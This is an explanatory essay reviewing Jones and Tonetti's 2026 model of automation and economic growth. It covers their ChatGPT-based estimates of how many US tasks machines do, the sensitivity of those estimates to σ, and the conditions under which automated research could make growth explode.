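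For example, suppose the capital share is 40% and the cost of automated tasks falls by 3% a year relative to human tasks. At σ = 0.3, spending on automated tasks falls by 2.1% a year relative to human tasks. To keep the capital share at 40%, machines have to take over about 0.8% of the remaining human work each year, measured by cost. If they take over less, income shifts toward workers, even though machines do more of the tasks. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) uses price changes and bottlenecks to argue that automation could benefit workers, but only under certain conditions.

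This balance may explain how the United States automated for decades without a large change in growth or income shares. The capital share in private business was 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000, then rose to 42% by 2023. In the model, faster automation or slower improvement in machines could explain the rise. Higher profits could also explain it, because the official data count them as income from capital, but Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, which rules out such profits.

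Jones and Tonetti keep the two forces, automation and better machines, and allow for more sources of growth. In Benjamin Jones and Liu's model, people are equally productive at every task and their productivity never rises. Jones and Tonetti let human productivity vary across tasks and over time, and add a term, Z, for all other sources of growth. They also estimate the automated share separately, whereas Benjamin Jones and Liu inferred it from industry data by assuming that productivity grew only through the two forces.

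Estimates of how fast machines improve seem to depend heavily on the method. Benjamin Jones and Liu found that the average productivity of machines at their tasks had barely grown in US manufacturing since 1960. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they study. The comparison isn't exact, because Jones and Tonetti don't report manufacturing as a whole. But if the older estimate is right, rapidly improving machines probably didn't drive most past growth.

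### Can the list of tasks stay fixed?

Jones and Tonetti treat work that nobody did in 1900, such as repairing computers or entering data into spreadsheets, as part of a new *procedure* for an old task. Since a firm uses only the cheapest procedure, inventing a better one is mathematically the same as raising ψₖ or ψₗ for that task.

The alternative is awkward when every task is essential, because adding a task can reduce total output. In the bakery with σ = 0.5, mixing and baking each have an output of 200, and total output is 100. With a third essential task, also with an output of 200, the formula gives 1/(0.005 + 0.005 + 0.005), or about 67, so adding the task cuts total output by a third. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks. They say it gives many of the same predictions but is much more complicated, and they leave it for future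 research.

The fixed list of tasks is reasonable for tilling, where the purpose of the work hasn't changed, but it leaves out some human work. If a computer takes over the accounts and a technician maintains the computer, the accounts count as automated, but the technician's work isn't a separate task on the list. The measurements have the same limitation, because Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed 75 years ago. If newer work is mostly done by people, their estimate of the automated share is too high for today's economy.

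### Are machines and people really interchangeable?

Within a task, Jones and Tonetti add the output of machines to the output of people. If one machine does the work of six farmhands, it does so whether the farm has one machine or a hundred. Using machines and people together brings no extra benefit, so a firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper.

The model assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, but most real work seems to combine the two. A tractor needs a driver, and a programmer working with an AI system may do better than either would alone. The model can handle such cases by dividing the work more finely. Pulling the plow and steering the tractor become separate tasks, and the engine takes over the pulling decades before satellite guidance takes over the steering. If the tasks are fine enough, the assumption is close to true by definition. Jones and Tonetti's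 measurements similarly allow a task to be partly automated, for example 35%.

If a machine does worse work than a person, the model can represent this only as lower output, so enough bad work can always replace good work. That is fine for tilling, where a second pass may fix a poor first one, but ten careless diagnoses can't replace a careful one. Kremer's O-ring theory instead assumes that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones. For tasks like diagnosis, a cheap but slightly unreliable machine may satisfy the cost condition and still be the wrong choice, so firms in the model would automate such tasks too early.

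## How much of past US growth came from automation?

Automation's contribution to growth depends on how much faster machines improved than people and how much work moved to machines. Government statistics cover output, capital, labor and income shares, but no agency has recorded what fraction of the economy's tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti got it from ChatGPT. They call this a "heroic measurement", and nearly all their historical results depend on it.

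### The official data

For their main series, Jones and Tonetti use Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data on private business from 1950 to 2023. Private business is roughly the economy without government, households and non-profits. Their agricultural data come from the Department of Agriculture and cover 1950 to 2021. For computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing (which includes software), they use accounts that the BLS compiles with the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Those accounts start only in 1987, and the estimates for these four industries stop in 2017.

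We can calculate growth in labor-augmenting productivity, A, from the TFP growth and income shares in these sources. But A rises both when people get better at their tasks and when they concentrate on fewer tasks. We can't separate these two effects using official statistics alone, so we also need the automation rate.

### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but that would have been a major undertaking and would have required detailed rules to keep the assistants' judgments consistent. They instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds.

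Jones and Tonetti's appendix prints the instructions they used for motor vehicles. They first asked for a list of 100 tasks that were essential to making cars both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle perform. Their examples included engine assembly, tire attachment and managing the factory. They also warned against leaving out work that machines now do completely, such as exterior painting.

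They then gave ChatGPT the list and asked what percentage of each task the industry had automated, such as 10% or 35%, every ten years from 1957 to 2017. They told it to use reputable empirical sources about the industry and to ignore theoretical work on economic growth, presumably so that the answers wouldn't just repeat economists' assumptions.

The automated share, β, is an unweighted average over all the tasks, so attaching tires counts as much as assembling engines. Equal weighting is correct within the model because the productivity terms already absorb differences in importance. However, it makes the estimate depend on what ChatGPT lists as a separate task.

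In the March draft, machines did about one third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They did less than half of the tasks in agriculture in 1950. In recent years, machines' share of tasks ranged from around 50% in retail trade to more than 85% in computers and electronics.

The human share of private-business tasks therefore fell from about 67% to 19% over 73 years, or 1.7% a year. Machines took over about 0.7% of all tasks each year, less than the 2% in Markus' Academy's summary of the finding. The automation rate was fairly steady over the period, slowing slightly after 2000, but it rose substantially in software.

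### How many people did each task employ?

Suppose machines take over two of the 100 tasks people still do. If every task employs the same number of people, this frees 2% of the workforce for the other 98 tasks. If the two tasks employ very few people, it frees almost nobody and A hardly changes. ChatGPT counted tasks, but the calculation depends on how much labor they use.

Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, the tasks machines are just taking over use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. If so, automating 2% of human tasks frees at least 2% of workers. They describe these tasks as having high labor costs, meaning many hours of work rather than high pay, since everyone in the model earns the same wage.

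Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Machines struggle to match our walking, vision and dexterity because these evolved over millions of years, whereas our skill at chess and advanced mathematics had no comparable period of evolution.

The paradox matters because people need more time for tasks they are bad at. When σ is below 1, a firm can't make up for a slow task by doing more of the others, so it assigns extra workers to the slow one. At σ = 0.3, a task at which people are half as productive as at another employs about 1.6 times as many workers. If machines are best at the tasks people are bad at, they will tend to take over the ones that use the most labor.

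This is plausible, but tasks also differ in size for reasons unrelated to how good people are at them. Nursing, cleaning and cooking employ millions of people, and all three have been slow to automate. If many of the remaining human tasks are this large, the next one to be automated may well employ fewer people than average. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that differences in importance weaken their argument, but they expect the assumption to still hold, by a smaller margin, as long as importance is unrelated to how good people are at a task.

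The error could be large if newly automated tasks differ from the average human task in how much labor they use. If they used only half as much, the true effect on A would be the same as if the automation rate had been half of what ChatGPT reported.

### How much faster did machines improve?

In the March draft, A grows by 2.3% a year in private business. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds 2.4 points (1.43 × 1.7), as shown above. That leaves about −0.1% a year for *baseline growth*, which is people's improvement at their own tasks plus all other sources of productivity. Under the assumption about labor, 2.4 is a minimum, so −0.1 is a maximum.

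TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so about 1.3 points must have come from machines improving faster than people. Machine tasks account for only 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 1.3/0.35, or 3.7, points a year faster than people. With unrounded data, the minimum difference is 3.6 points.

The same calculation for the other sectors gives:

| Sector | TFP growth | Automation rate | Baseline growth, at most | Gap between machines and people, at least |
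|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

*Percent or percentage points a year, March 2026 draft, σ = 0.3.*

Retail trade has the second-largest gap even though machines took over its tasks most slowly. This is because capital receives only 20% of the sector's income, so machines have to improve very fast to account for even ordinary TFP growth.

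The baseline column is harder to believe. It implies that, outside agriculture and computers, people's own improvement and every other source of productivity together added almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti note that official statistics already count a better-educated workforce as more labor, so the benefits of schooling don't appear in this column. They also ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

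But people can also get better at a task when someone discovers a better method. Pediatricians who tell parents to put babies to sleep on their backs do a better job than those in 1950 who didn't know to, without using any machine. In the model, better methods like this count as human improvement. It would be surprising if 73 years of them had added nothing, unless something else was lowering productivity. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the economy may have become worse at allocating resources, which would offset some human progress, but they don't measure this effect.

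### Freezing automation in 1950

Machines would have improved at the tasks they already did even without further automation, so their fast improvement doesn't measure how much automation contributed to growth. To isolate that contribution, Jones and Tonetti imagine an economy in which machines keep the tasks they had in 1950 but take on no new ones. Machines and people still improve at their historical rates, and capital and labor still grow as they actually did.

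In this frozen economy, the capital share falls as machines make their old tasks cheaper, because no new tasks move to machines to offset the decline. The lost TFP growth is

(actual capital share − frozen capital share) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

To find the frozen capital share, they undo the shift of income from labor to capital that automation caused each year. For the individual sectors, the formula is

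frozen ratio ≤ actual ratio × exp(−sum of x/s_K over all years)

where each ratio is capital income divided by labor income, x is the automation rate and s_K is the actual capital share. If machines take over tasks that earn 2% of labor's income, labor loses 2% and capital gains the same number of dollars, so the ratio rises by about 2% divided by the capital share.

Agriculture shows how strong this effect is. In 2021, capital earned 65.5% of the sector's income, or $1.90 for every dollar that labor earned. An automation rate of 2.0% a year for 71 years, divided by an average capital share of 0.57, comes to about 2.5. Multiplying $1.90 by exp(−2.5) gives 16 cents for every dollar that labor earns, or a capital share of 14%. The exact yearly data give 12.7%.

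| Sector | Frozen since | Actual capital share in last year | Frozen capital share, at most | TFP growth lost per year, at least | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 42.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 65.5% | 12.7% | 0.9 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 45.9% | 3.3% | 2.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 52.4% | 16.1% | 1.0 points | 57% |
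| Retail trade | 1987 | 25.9% | 2.2% | 0.8 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 46.3% | 10.2% | 0.9 points | 50% |

*March 2026 draft, σ = 0.3.*

In the calculation for private business, wages and the rental price of capital also adjust, because freezing automation across the whole economy would change both. The capital share then falls to almost zero. Losing 87% of TFP growth would have left productivity in 2023 only about 12% above its 1950 level, instead of about 140% above it.

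The four industries lose a smaller fraction mainly because their freeze starts in 1987. In the first year of a freeze, machines do the tasks they would have done anyway, so nothing is lost. The loss grows as the frozen economy falls further behind the actual one, and the freeze in these industries lasts only 30 years.

Agriculture needs a different explanation, since its freeze also starts in 1950. It loses almost as much growth as private business, 0.9 percentage points against 1.0, but this is only 28% of its growth, compared with 87% for private business, mostly because agricultural TFP grew nearly three times as fast. Up to 1.5 points a year of agricultural TFP growth came from baseline growth, which may include better seeds and livestock. Jones and Tonetti say that agriculture's high capital share had further to fall and that its gap between machines and people is the smallest of any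 sector. Both are true, but they explain little of the difference.

Computers are a more extreme case. The industry loses 2.5 points of its 12.8% annual TFP growth, more than any other sector, but that is only 20% of the total. As much as 9 points came from baseline growth. This more likely reflects better chips than workers in chip factories improving by 9% a year, because Jones and Tonetti count quality improvements among the other sources of productivity, and a chip with more transistors is a better product even if the same people and machines make it.

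### What the freeze leaves out

If capital's share of income had fallen to zero, all the machines, buildings and land in private business would have earned practically nothing. Investors would have stopped building factories long before that, but in the counterfactual they keep adding capital at the historical rate. With less investment, capital would have been scarcer and, with σ below 1, would have kept a larger share of income. TFP would then have lost less than 87% of its growth, although the smaller capital stock would also have reduced output.

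The freeze would probably have changed research too, since some inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would have looked for better ways for people to do them. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would shift, and present the freeze as an accounting tool rather than a realistic alternative history.

The contributions of automation and better machines to TFP growth overlap because each depends on the other, so we also can't divide that growth into 87% caused by automation and 13% caused by everything else. If machines had continued to take over tasks but had improved only as fast as people, growth would have equaled the baseline of −0.1%. We could therefore just as well say that better machines caused more than 100% of TFP growth.

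### How much do the results depend on σ?

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculations with other values of σ and with half of ChatGPT's automation rate. For private business, the two drafts give the following results:

| σ | Automation rate | Baseline growth, at most | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| 0.3 (March baseline) | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
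| 0.5 (January baseline) | 1.7% | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| 0.3 | half | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |
| 0.5 | half | 0.7% | 1.2 points | 45% |

*The last row is from the January 2026 draft and the others are from March.*

A higher σ raises all the estimates of automation's contribution because it increases the multiplier 1/(1−σ) on the automation rate. More of the growth in A then comes from concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so human improvement accounts for less growth and machines account for more.

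At σ = 0.5, the results don't make sense. A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen without automation, and baseline growth of −0.9% a year means that the productivity of people and everything else combined almost halved between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless used σ = 0.5 as their baseline in January.

The lower σ explains why the smallest gap for any sector fell from 5 points in January to 3 in March. Jones and Tonetti warned in January that better measurement of automation could change their results, but this change came from a revised assumption. The automation rates for all six sectors are the same in both drafts, to one decimal place.

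The summer revision lowered σ again, to 0.2. With the other inputs kept at their March values, the gap for private business would be about 2.8 points, and about 70% of TFP growth would be lost. Automation would still account for most of TFP growth, but a smaller share than in either earlier draft.

### What if ChatGPT is wrong?

The automation rate matters even more than σ. Halving it cuts the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business, and from 3.8 points to −1.0 in software. The method could then no longer establish that machines improved faster, though the true gaps may be larger than these minimums.

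The March draft doesn't report the lost growth for this case, but a gap of 0.1 points and an average capital share of 35% imply a guaranteed loss of at most about 4% of TFP growth, compared with 87% in the main estimate. The January draft looked more robust on this test, with 45% still lost, because its higher σ made every estimate larger to begin with.

An error of this size is plausible. If machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 64% rather than 81% in 2023, the automation rate would be half of ChatGPT's estimate. Smaller errors also matter. Suppose ChatGPT's list of 100 tasks left out ten that people have always done, such as negotiating with suppliers or calming angry customers. Adding them would lower the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.3% and the gap from 3.6 points to about 2.

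Adding tasks that machines already did in 1950 would not change the automation rate. It raises the automated share in every year, but the number of human tasks still falls by the same percentage. Adding tasks that moved from people to machines during the period raises the rate, whereas adding the ten missing human tasks would lower it. The instruction to remember fully mechanized work such as painting cars might therefore push the estimate up.

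Another concern is that ChatGPT's instructions define automated tasks as those done "without human involvement". It is hard to believe that 81% of the work in private business fits this definition, even counting only tasks that existed in 1950. A truck still needs a driver, and most machine tools need someone to set them up. ChatGPT could give partial scores, but if it counted work that people do with machines as fully automated, the automated share is too high.

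The model gives another reason to suspect that the rate is too high. At σ = 0.3, any automation rate above 1.6% makes baseline growth in private business negative, and ChatGPT's rate is 1.7%. If better methods and management have added to growth since 1950, then either the automation rate or σ should be lower, or the newly automated tasks used less labor than assumed.

It makes sense to use an AI model for this job because it can apply the same instructions to every industry, it lists its sources, and anyone can rerun the exercise for little money. Averaging over 100 tasks also partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't cancel errors that affect every task in the same direction. There is probably little evidence on how far car factories had automated tire attachment in 1957. Where sources are missing, ChatGPT may fill in a smooth trend between the dates it has evidence for, which could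 be why the automation rate looks so steady.

The instructions given to ChatGPT also contain mistakes. Jones and Tonetti describe judging 150 tasks for every year from 1920 to 2020, but the printed instructions ask for 100 tasks and seven dates. The instructions for motor vehicles tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agricultural version. These mistakes probably didn't change the answers much. In both drafts, Jones and Tonetti promise to refine the instructions, run them many times, and calculate standard errors from the results. The standard errors would measure how consistent ChatGPT's answers are, but ChatGPT could give the same wrong answer every time.

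A comparison with independent data would be more convincing. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, also used language models to measure workers' exposure to new technology, over almost two centuries. They combined their measures with census counts of employment by occupation and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations with better-paid and better-educated workers. Exposure to technology isn't the same as automation, so their results can't confirm the 81%. But a similar comparison could show whether employment fell in the kinds of work that ChatGPT classified as automated, and whether as many people did those tasks as Jones and Tonetti assume.

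Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate automation from industry data rather than by asking an AI model. They can do this because, in their framework, automation always lowers labor's share of income and new human tasks always raise it. They find that machines displaced workers faster over the three decades before their study than in earlier decades, especially in manufacturing. ChatGPT's estimates for private business show no such acceleration. Both could be right if recently automated tasks had employed more people than earlier ones, but then a steady count of automated tasks would not reflect the change in how much labor automation frees.

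In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the economist Robin Hanson describes another study, done with Keller Scholl, that looked for a recent automation revolution across all US jobs and found no net change in the overall level of automation. This conflicts less with ChatGPT's estimates than it seems to, because when a machine takes over a task completely, the task disappears from people's jobs, and what remains may be no more automated than before. For example, a bookkeeper who no longer adds up columns by hand may spend the day talking to clients. A survey of jobs can therefore miss automation that a fixed list of tasks would count.

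## What happens to growth when research is automated too?

Jones and Tonetti only needed to know how fast machines improved to measure past automation, but to forecast growth they also have to explain why machines improve. The second half of their March draft therefore adds research to the model. Machines can take over research tasks as well as production tasks, which creates a feedback loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

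### Once around the loop

With the March values for private business, the loop works like this:

1. The stock of ideas, Q, starts out growing by 1% a year.
2. Each extra 1% of ideas makes machines 4.13% better at their tasks and people 0.5% better at theirs.
3. Machines become cheaper relative to people, so firms hand over more tasks. Rising wages speed this up.
4. Output rises. The economy invests 20% of it in new capital and spends another fixed fraction on research.
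5. The larger research budget produces more ideas.

The last step depends on the idea production function:

Q̇ = q̄ × R^λ × Q^φ

Here Q̇ is the number of new ideas a year, R is research spending, and q̄ is a constant that sets how productive research is. The exponent λ describes how the number of new ideas responds to spending. At λ = 1, doubling the budget doubles the number of new ideas, while a lower value would mean that some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. They help if φ is positive, but if it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more spending to find.

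Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on the 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues on ideas getting harder to find. At φ = −2, a given research budget produces a quarter as many new ideas once the stock of ideas has doubled. Since the stock is also twice as large, its growth rate falls to an eighth of what it was. Research spending therefore has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep ideas growing at a steady rate.

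R is an amount of ordinary output, as if laboratories bought some of everything the economy makes. This keeps the model simple, because a single automated share β covers both production and research. But it also means that, in the model, AI can't automate research sooner than it automates baking or plumbing.

### Three possible endings

Historical data can't tell us whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

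| Long-run case | Capital share | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | Slows to the rate at which people improve |
| The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Settles or explodes, depending on Φ |
| Machines take over every task by a finite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

**People keep some tasks.** Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades, people will probably still help dementia patients who become confused at night, rewire renovated buildings and teach kindergarten. If people keep some essential tasks forever, machine tasks eventually become practically free and all income goes to labor. Growth then depends on people getting better at the tasks they still do.

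Jones and Tonetti base this final growth rate on human improvement of 0.5% a year. Their equations imply an even lower rate of about 0.2%, because people improve through new ideas, and a slowly growing economy produces fewer of them.

Income would still rise a long way before growth slowed. All workers would move into the last 3% of tasks as machines took over the rest. Starting from the 2023 figures, the formula for labor-augmenting productivity implies that this shift alone would make income about 18 times as high.

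**People do a shrinking share of the tasks.** In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case, machines can eventually do any task except the very hardest, so people always have some work left. Capital's share of income stays roughly stable because machine tasks get cheaper about as fast as machines take on new ones. Aghion and colleagues had already found this pattern in a simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth in that simulation is steady, and labor ends up with about two thirds of income while doing almost none of the tasks.

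When capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person has three parts: people's own improvement, 1.43 times the automation rate (at σ = 0.3), and growth from other sources, which starts at −0.6% a year in the March draft and fades to zero. Growth can therefore accelerate without capital's share rising, as long as the automation rate rises.

Once machines do every task, output depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. At the start of the March simulation, a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year. The economy invests 20% of that, or 8 cents, and loses 5 cents to depreciation, so capital grows by 3% a year. If machines did every task and each dollar of capital produced 80 cents, capital would grow by 11%. At $1.60, it would grow by 27%.

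Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. If machines do all production but ideas still arrive at a steady pace, growth rises without limit but is finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, faster growth speeds up discovery, and output can become infinite at a finite date. In their research example, this second explosion happens when φ is positive. It also happens in Jones and Tonetti's model at φ = −2, because the research budget grows with what machines produce.

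### How strong does the feedback have to be?

In the baseline case, research spending has to grow by 3% for every 1% of growth in ideas. The loop in which new ideas raise output and higher output funds more research therefore sustains itself only if 1% more ideas eventually raises output by at least 3%.

In the private-business calibration, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.13% better. Machine tasks account for 36% of costs in the long run, so output rises by about 1.5%. Part of this extra output goes into more machines, which brings the gain to 2.4%. People's own improvement adds another 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 2.9%, just short of what the loop needs.

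In the computer calibration, the same 1% makes machines 9.96% better and raises output by 6.2%, about twice what the loop needs.

Jones and Tonetti summarize this calculation in a single number:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θₗ + θₖ × s*/(1−s*)]

The bracket is the percentage gain in output per person from 1% more ideas. In it, θₗ and θₖ are the effects of ideas on people and machines (0.5 and 4.13 for private business), and s* is the long-run capital share. The fraction in front is 1/3, because of the rising cost of finding ideas. Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

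long-run growth = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. Suppose the population grows by 1%. Output grows with it and pays for more research, and the resulting ideas raise income per person by 0.95%. That income pays for still more research, which adds another 0.90%, then 0.86%, and so on. The gains add up to 19%, which is Jones and Tonetti's long-run growth rate for private business.

As Φ approaches 1, these rounds of gains take longer to fade and their sum grows very quickly:

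| Φ | Long-run growth if population grows 1% a year | If population grows 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 49.5% |
| Above 1 | Explosion | Explosion |

The 19% is therefore a poor guide to the distant future, because it depends heavily on φ, and nobody can measure the difficulty of finding ideas that precisely. If φ were −2.5 instead of −2, long-run growth would be 4.5%, and if φ were −1.5, growth would explode. Just leaving Φ unrounded, instead of rounding it to two decimal places, changes the 19% to 20%.

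The formula also relies on population growing by 1% a year forever. If the population stops growing, as it already has in several rich countries, growth in income per person eventually falls to zero for any Φ below 1.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to their historical measurements:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

For private business, this gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 0.98. We can use the same approximation to see what happens when the two most doubtful inputs change:

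| σ | Automation rate | Φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.88 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.98 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.30 | Explosion |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |

*March 2026 inputs, with 1% population growth.*

If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the feedback is too weak to sustain even today's 2% growth. But if σ is 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti used in January, the historical pattern would be enough for a growth explosion. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Φ for private business is above or below 1. Φ is further from 1 in the computer calibration, but that value depends on the whole economy improving like one exceptional industry.

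Whether Φ is slightly above or below 1 makes little difference for a long time. When Φ is above 1, Jones and Tonetti estimate the time until income becomes infinite as 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth). That is about 23 years with a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, though income takes longer to become infinite in their full simulation. With a Φ of 1.13 and initial growth of 2%, it is about 370 years.

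### A probable mix-up in the March draft

The value 1.13 comes from a discrepancy in the March parameter table. The model ranks tasks from 0, the easiest for machines, to 1, the hardest. In the baseline case, machines' productivity relative to people at task i is proportional to

f(i) = (1−i)^µ / (1 + µ₀(1−i)^µ)

The parameter µ sets how steeply machines' ability drops near the hardest tasks, and µ₀ flattens the ability curve among the easier ones. Machines take over the last human tasks more slowly when the drop is steeper. The long-run capital share is 1/(µ(1−σ)).

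Jones and Tonetti list µ as 3.46 and µ₀ as 3.93, and say that a µ of 3.46 gives a capital share of about 0.36, but it gives 0.41. A µ of 3.93 gives a share of 0.36 and the reported Φ values of 0.95 and 2.06. With µ at 3.46, Φ for private business would be 1.13, and the "historical patterns" scenario would produce an explosion.

The two labels are probably swapped. Their graph of the simulated capital share also suggests this. It shows 37.1%, which is what their formula gives with the labels swapped when machines do 81% of tasks. With the labels as printed, the formula gives about 42%. The printed order happens to match the measured capital share in 2023, but it isn't what they plotted. So the simulations seem to have used the right values, and the mistake is only in the text.

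### Can growth explode while people still have work?

Aghion and colleagues found that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it equals 1, growth can explode even if only some tasks are automated. In their example, machines do half of the production tasks and half of the research tasks, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if a 1% increase in ideas directly raises output by more than 0.5%. At Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2, the threshold would be 3%.

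If the elasticity is below 1, Aghion and colleagues conclude that machines have to take over every task.

Jones and Tonetti's baseline case is a partial exception. With a Φ of 2.06, people still do some tasks at every date before the explosion. But the automation rate rises without limit, so the human share of tasks reaches zero at the moment income becomes infinite. If people must always do some essential fraction of the work, there is no explosion at any value of Φ.

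Full automation may not be enough either. One obstacle is that good ideas may be running out. People now need many years of training to reach the frontier of a field, which an AI that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid. But better researchers only partly help if there are fewer good ideas left to find. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

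Physical laws are another obstacle. Aghion and colleagues point out that power plants have improved far less than computers, and that thermodynamics limits their efficiency. If power is essential and hard to improve, it could become a weak link even if production needed no people. Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case leaves this out because a single stock of ideas improves every machine at the same rate.

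Faster research could also weaken the incentive to do it. Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that need a first step by machines and a second by people. If machines do the first step almost instantly, new products replace old ones so quickly that companies earn too little from each to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, innovation tapers off. Patents or public funding could reduce this problem, so it is a weaker objection than the physical one.

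### Weak links inside the laboratory

Research may have its own bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among research tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In his main examples, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, so bottlenecks are weaker than in Jones and Tonetti's economy.

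About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would advance only 2.25 times as fast. This estimate uses the formula for an economy that can move freed inputs to the remaining tasks, because a laboratory can shift its budget to whatever is still scarce. If AI did only half of the non-labor tasks, with equipment and buildings doing the rest, even infinitely capable AI would speed up research by 44%.

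AI does far more when it also takes over human research tasks:

| Human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of research, elasticity 0.5 | Speed of research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 48 times |

*Initial speed for a given budget, if machines become infinitely productive at every task they do.*

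Benjamin Jones reports the results for 0%, 25% and 90% at an elasticity of 0.5, and the others follow from his formula. He also finds that for a tenfold speed-up, machines must take over at least about half of today's human research tasks, however capable the machines are. They need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if they take over 60% of those tasks, and ten times as productive if they take over 80%. So once AI is very capable, giving it another research task helps more than making it better at the ones it already does.

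The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. But they estimated these elasticities from differences between people on research teams. A weak colleague may hold back a team more or less than a missing machine would, so the estimates may not apply to AI.

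The speed-ups in the table apply only at the start, because later ideas are harder to find. At φ = −2, making research ten times as productive would make the stock of ideas grow ten times as fast at first. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, leaving the stock only about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been. This calculation leaves out the feedback that Φ measures, in which higher output pays for more research.

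The limits also differ between fields. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because almost all the work is thinking. He expects smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this difference because it has a single stock of ideas. If AI produces new software ideas much faster than new medicines, then in the model those software ideas also improve the machines in every other industry.

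## How fast does growth rise in the simulations?

Jones and Tonetti simulate a slow case and a fast case, running their March model forward from 2020. In the slow case, AI continues the historical trend in private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast case, that gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it was in the computer industry. Nearly everything else is the same in both cases, including the σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti consider the two cases extremes and expect the real transition to mix both.

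Both starting growth rates follow from the equation for past TFP growth, once we add the growth of capital per person:

growth in income per person = baseline growth + capital share × (gap between machines and people + growth in capital per person)

At the start, baseline growth is −0.1%, the capital share is 37.1%, and capital per person grows by 2% a year. The slow case begins at −0.1 + 0.371 × (3.6 + 2.0) = 2.0%, which matches the long-run US trend. The fast case begins at −0.1 + 0.371 × (9.5 + 2.0) = 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. So about half of the fast case's initial growth comes from an assumed jump in 2020, before the feedback loop has any effect.

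### The slow case

In the March draft, growth in the slow case reaches 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti also report that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth.

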